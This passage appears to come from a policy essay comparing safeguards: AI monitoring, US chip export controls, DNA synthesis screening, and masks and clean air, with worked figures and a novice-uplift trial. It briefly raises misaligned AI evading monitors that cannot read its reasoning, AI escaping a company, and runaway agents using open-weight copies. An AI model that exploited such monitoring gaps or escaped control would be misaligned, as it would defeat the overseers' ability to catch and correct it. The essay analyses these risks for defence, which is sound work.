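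If that standard never came, monitoring would be weaker in several categories at once. Anthropic relies on monitoring under its thresholds for both misaligned AI and automated research, and OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment can include a second AI that monitors the first. Misuse detection would suffer less, because classifiers can still scan what customers type. Monitors that check a system's actions would also keep working, although a small edit to a company's code may look ordinary to a monitor that can't see the system's reasoning. OpenAI says developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

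### Who can buy or rent chips

US compute controls mostly restrict which countries' companies can use advanced chips. Until recently, they covered physical exports much better than rented computing. The Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) quotes a congressman complaining that China could "access our tech through the cloud".

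On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close that gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips running at full power. Data centres and chip exporters must also find out who owns or controls their customers.

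Chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now also need a licence, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, but The Vanguard USA reported that it would take effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

Enforcement has been uneven. The November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, worldwide limits that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought advanced chips without a licence, although Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion of servers with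 Nvidia chips to China.

The government also permits some sales. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters could get licences to ship certain chips to China and Macau, up to 50% of the volume of the same product they ship to users in the United States. President Trump defended such sales when the November rule came out. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*.

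None of these export rules limits how much computing an American developer uses at home. They rely on licences and customer checks, and don't give officials the power to shut off a dangerous system, a power Hendrycks and colleagues wanted for dealing with rogue AIs. In practice, compute controls therefore offer some protection against foreign rivals but very little against an AI system that escapes from an American company.

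### Large training runs and cheap copies

Chip limits have most effect when a capability is new and takes an enormous training run to produce. The US government measures a chip in TPP, or total processing performance, which multiplies its maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The November threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore 1.2 × 10¹⁹ bit operations per second. Matheny's example threshold for reporting a training run was 10²⁷ bit operations. A cluster exactly at the new threshold would complete such a run in:

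10²⁷ / (1.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 83 million seconds ≈ 32 months

Real training is slower because chips never run at maximum speed the whole time. A company that could rent only this much would fall far behind its competitors.

But the computing needed for a given capability falls as researchers find better methods. If it halves every h months, the amount needed after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the amount needed today. The speed of this decline is difficult to establish. It depends on which test defines the capability, and a technique that saves a great deal of computing in a huge model may save little in a small one. The table takes three possible halving times and shows how long the same cluster would need to produce a model as capable as the one from the 32-month run.

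| Halving time | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months | About 2 weeks |
| 16 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The threshold stops being much of an obstacle within two years under the fastest decline, but still causes a substantial delay after four years under the slowest. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then need to license and inspect many more customers with harmless purposes.

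Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without repeating the training, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than the training did. A limit on large training runs therefore protects the public from a new capability only until an open-weight model matches it. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, the limit protects the public for about six months. Estimates of this lag can easily differ, because an open model may match a closed one on one test and remain well behind on another.

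Export controls might lengthen the lag. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes China's AI ecosystem as more open-source and therefore harder to govern through model safeguards. A chip shortage that slows Chinese developers probably delays some of the open models that people elsewhere would download. But once such a model is available, chip limits become much less effective against terrorists, criminals and runaway AI agents alike, since all of them can use the same cheap copy.

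### Screening DNA orders

Governments have done more about DNA screening than about most other biosecurity measures. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on it. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological dangers, explains the policy in detail.

Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm their customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers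 who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The 2024 US framework already required recipients of federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. That framework relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves, whereas NIST will now test them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, therefore slightly overstates the novelty of the new rules when it presents them as a change from voluntary to mandatory screening.

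The policy will not be in full force until October 2027, and it has large gaps. It doesn't apply to private buyers or to purchases outside the United States. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. NIST may not get the funding its work depends on, and a future president could revise the whole policy.

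A law could cover every supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate DNA synthesis, and the House of Representatives has a similar bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with several leaders of DNA synthesis companies, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to the think tank FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had passed neither bill.

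About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and ChinaTalk warns that a single lax supplier can undermine the rest. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the American rules without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

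The software also needs constant maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before the study came out. More recently, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel developed a method that assesses a DNA order as a whole. It made no mistakes on their test data, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report. Real orders are more varied than a test set, so the method will probably make some errors in practice.

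*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would face effective screening 72% of the time. Attackers might not choose at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want it to be hard to tell which suppliers would let an order through.

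### Early detection, masks and clean air

Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, discovering an outbreak 12 days sooner means that one-eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. The outbreak keeps growing if nobody responds, so the benefit depends on hospitals and governments as well as sensors.

Much of the detection system is still missing or informal. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and that past discoveries have depended more on luck than on planning. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can recognise both natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.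 Even so, someone would have to collect a sample before the model could be useful.

Masks show how a very effective device can give incomplete protection. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people whom each patient infects, and an outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Suppose a disease has an R of 3, and people wear respirators that remove 99% of particles during 60% of their risky contacts. If the chance of infection falls in proportion to the particles they breathe in, then:

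R = 3 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.01) ≈ 1.2

The outbreak still grows, but more slowly. To stop it with respirators alone, people would have to wear them in just over 67% of risky contacts. If far-UV lamps or filters also removed 40% of the particles in the air wherever people meet, R would fall to about 0.7 and the outbreak would shrink.

These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores infections that don't spread through the air, but it shows why the stock of respirators matters less than how many people have one and wear it. Lamps and filters work without any effort from the people in the room, but somebody has to install them before the outbreak. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help with a natural pandemic too, and calls screening one tool among many.

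### How large is the threat from novices?

The value of these defences also depends on how likely an attack is. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on producing a virus.

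In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and only nine people succeeded across both groups. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range included no effect.

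On-screen tests had suggested a bigger danger than the trial did. One of the trial's authors wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A newer SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' chats may explain part of the difference. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, it found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

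If so, better models could remove part of the obstacle. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that newer models keep improving on the group's biology tests, even counting the questions they refuse. A low success rate in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a novice would do with a model from late 2026. The trial also didn't test experts, who need less help and could do more with it.

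In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a much larger effect, with AI making novices five times as successful. If novices account for a share s of today's risk, their part grows fivefold and everything else stays the same, total risk becomes 1 + 4s times its present level, which equals 2 when s is 25%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but on this reading about three-quarters of the present risk comes from other sources, such as skilled attackers and laboratory accidents. Masks and clean air could reduce that part of the risk, but monitoring chatbots to catch novices would not.

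### Depth against breadth

Monitoring applies to more categories than any other measure, but its depth also varies the most. It is especially valuable because it can reveal dangers nobody planned for. None of the taxonomies anticipated anything quite like the Hugging Face break-in, yet a security tool raised an alert two weeks beforehand. Developers can also use monitoring to check whether their other safeguards are working. OpenAI knows how Astra behaves largely because it monitors the model, and it would lose some of that knowledge if future models became much harder to read.

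Compute controls are narrower, and they become less effective as training gets cheaper. But they can work before a dangerous system exists, and they don't require anyone to predict how that system would attack. They mostly provide time. If they delayed a dangerous capability from early 2027 to 2029, the American screening policy would be in full force when the capability arrived, and suppliers would be closer to the 2030 targets. The delay would be worth much less if governments didn't use the time.

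Biosecurity offers several layers of protection against biological attacks, though it can't help with a power cut or the gradual loss of human control. If screening, early detection and protective equipment each independently removed 30% of the risk from biological attacks, together they would remove about 66%. A mask would protect people just as well even if an AI system could fool every monitor at OpenAI. The layers are not completely independent, though, because a government that lost interest in pandemics could cut funding for all of them in a single budget.
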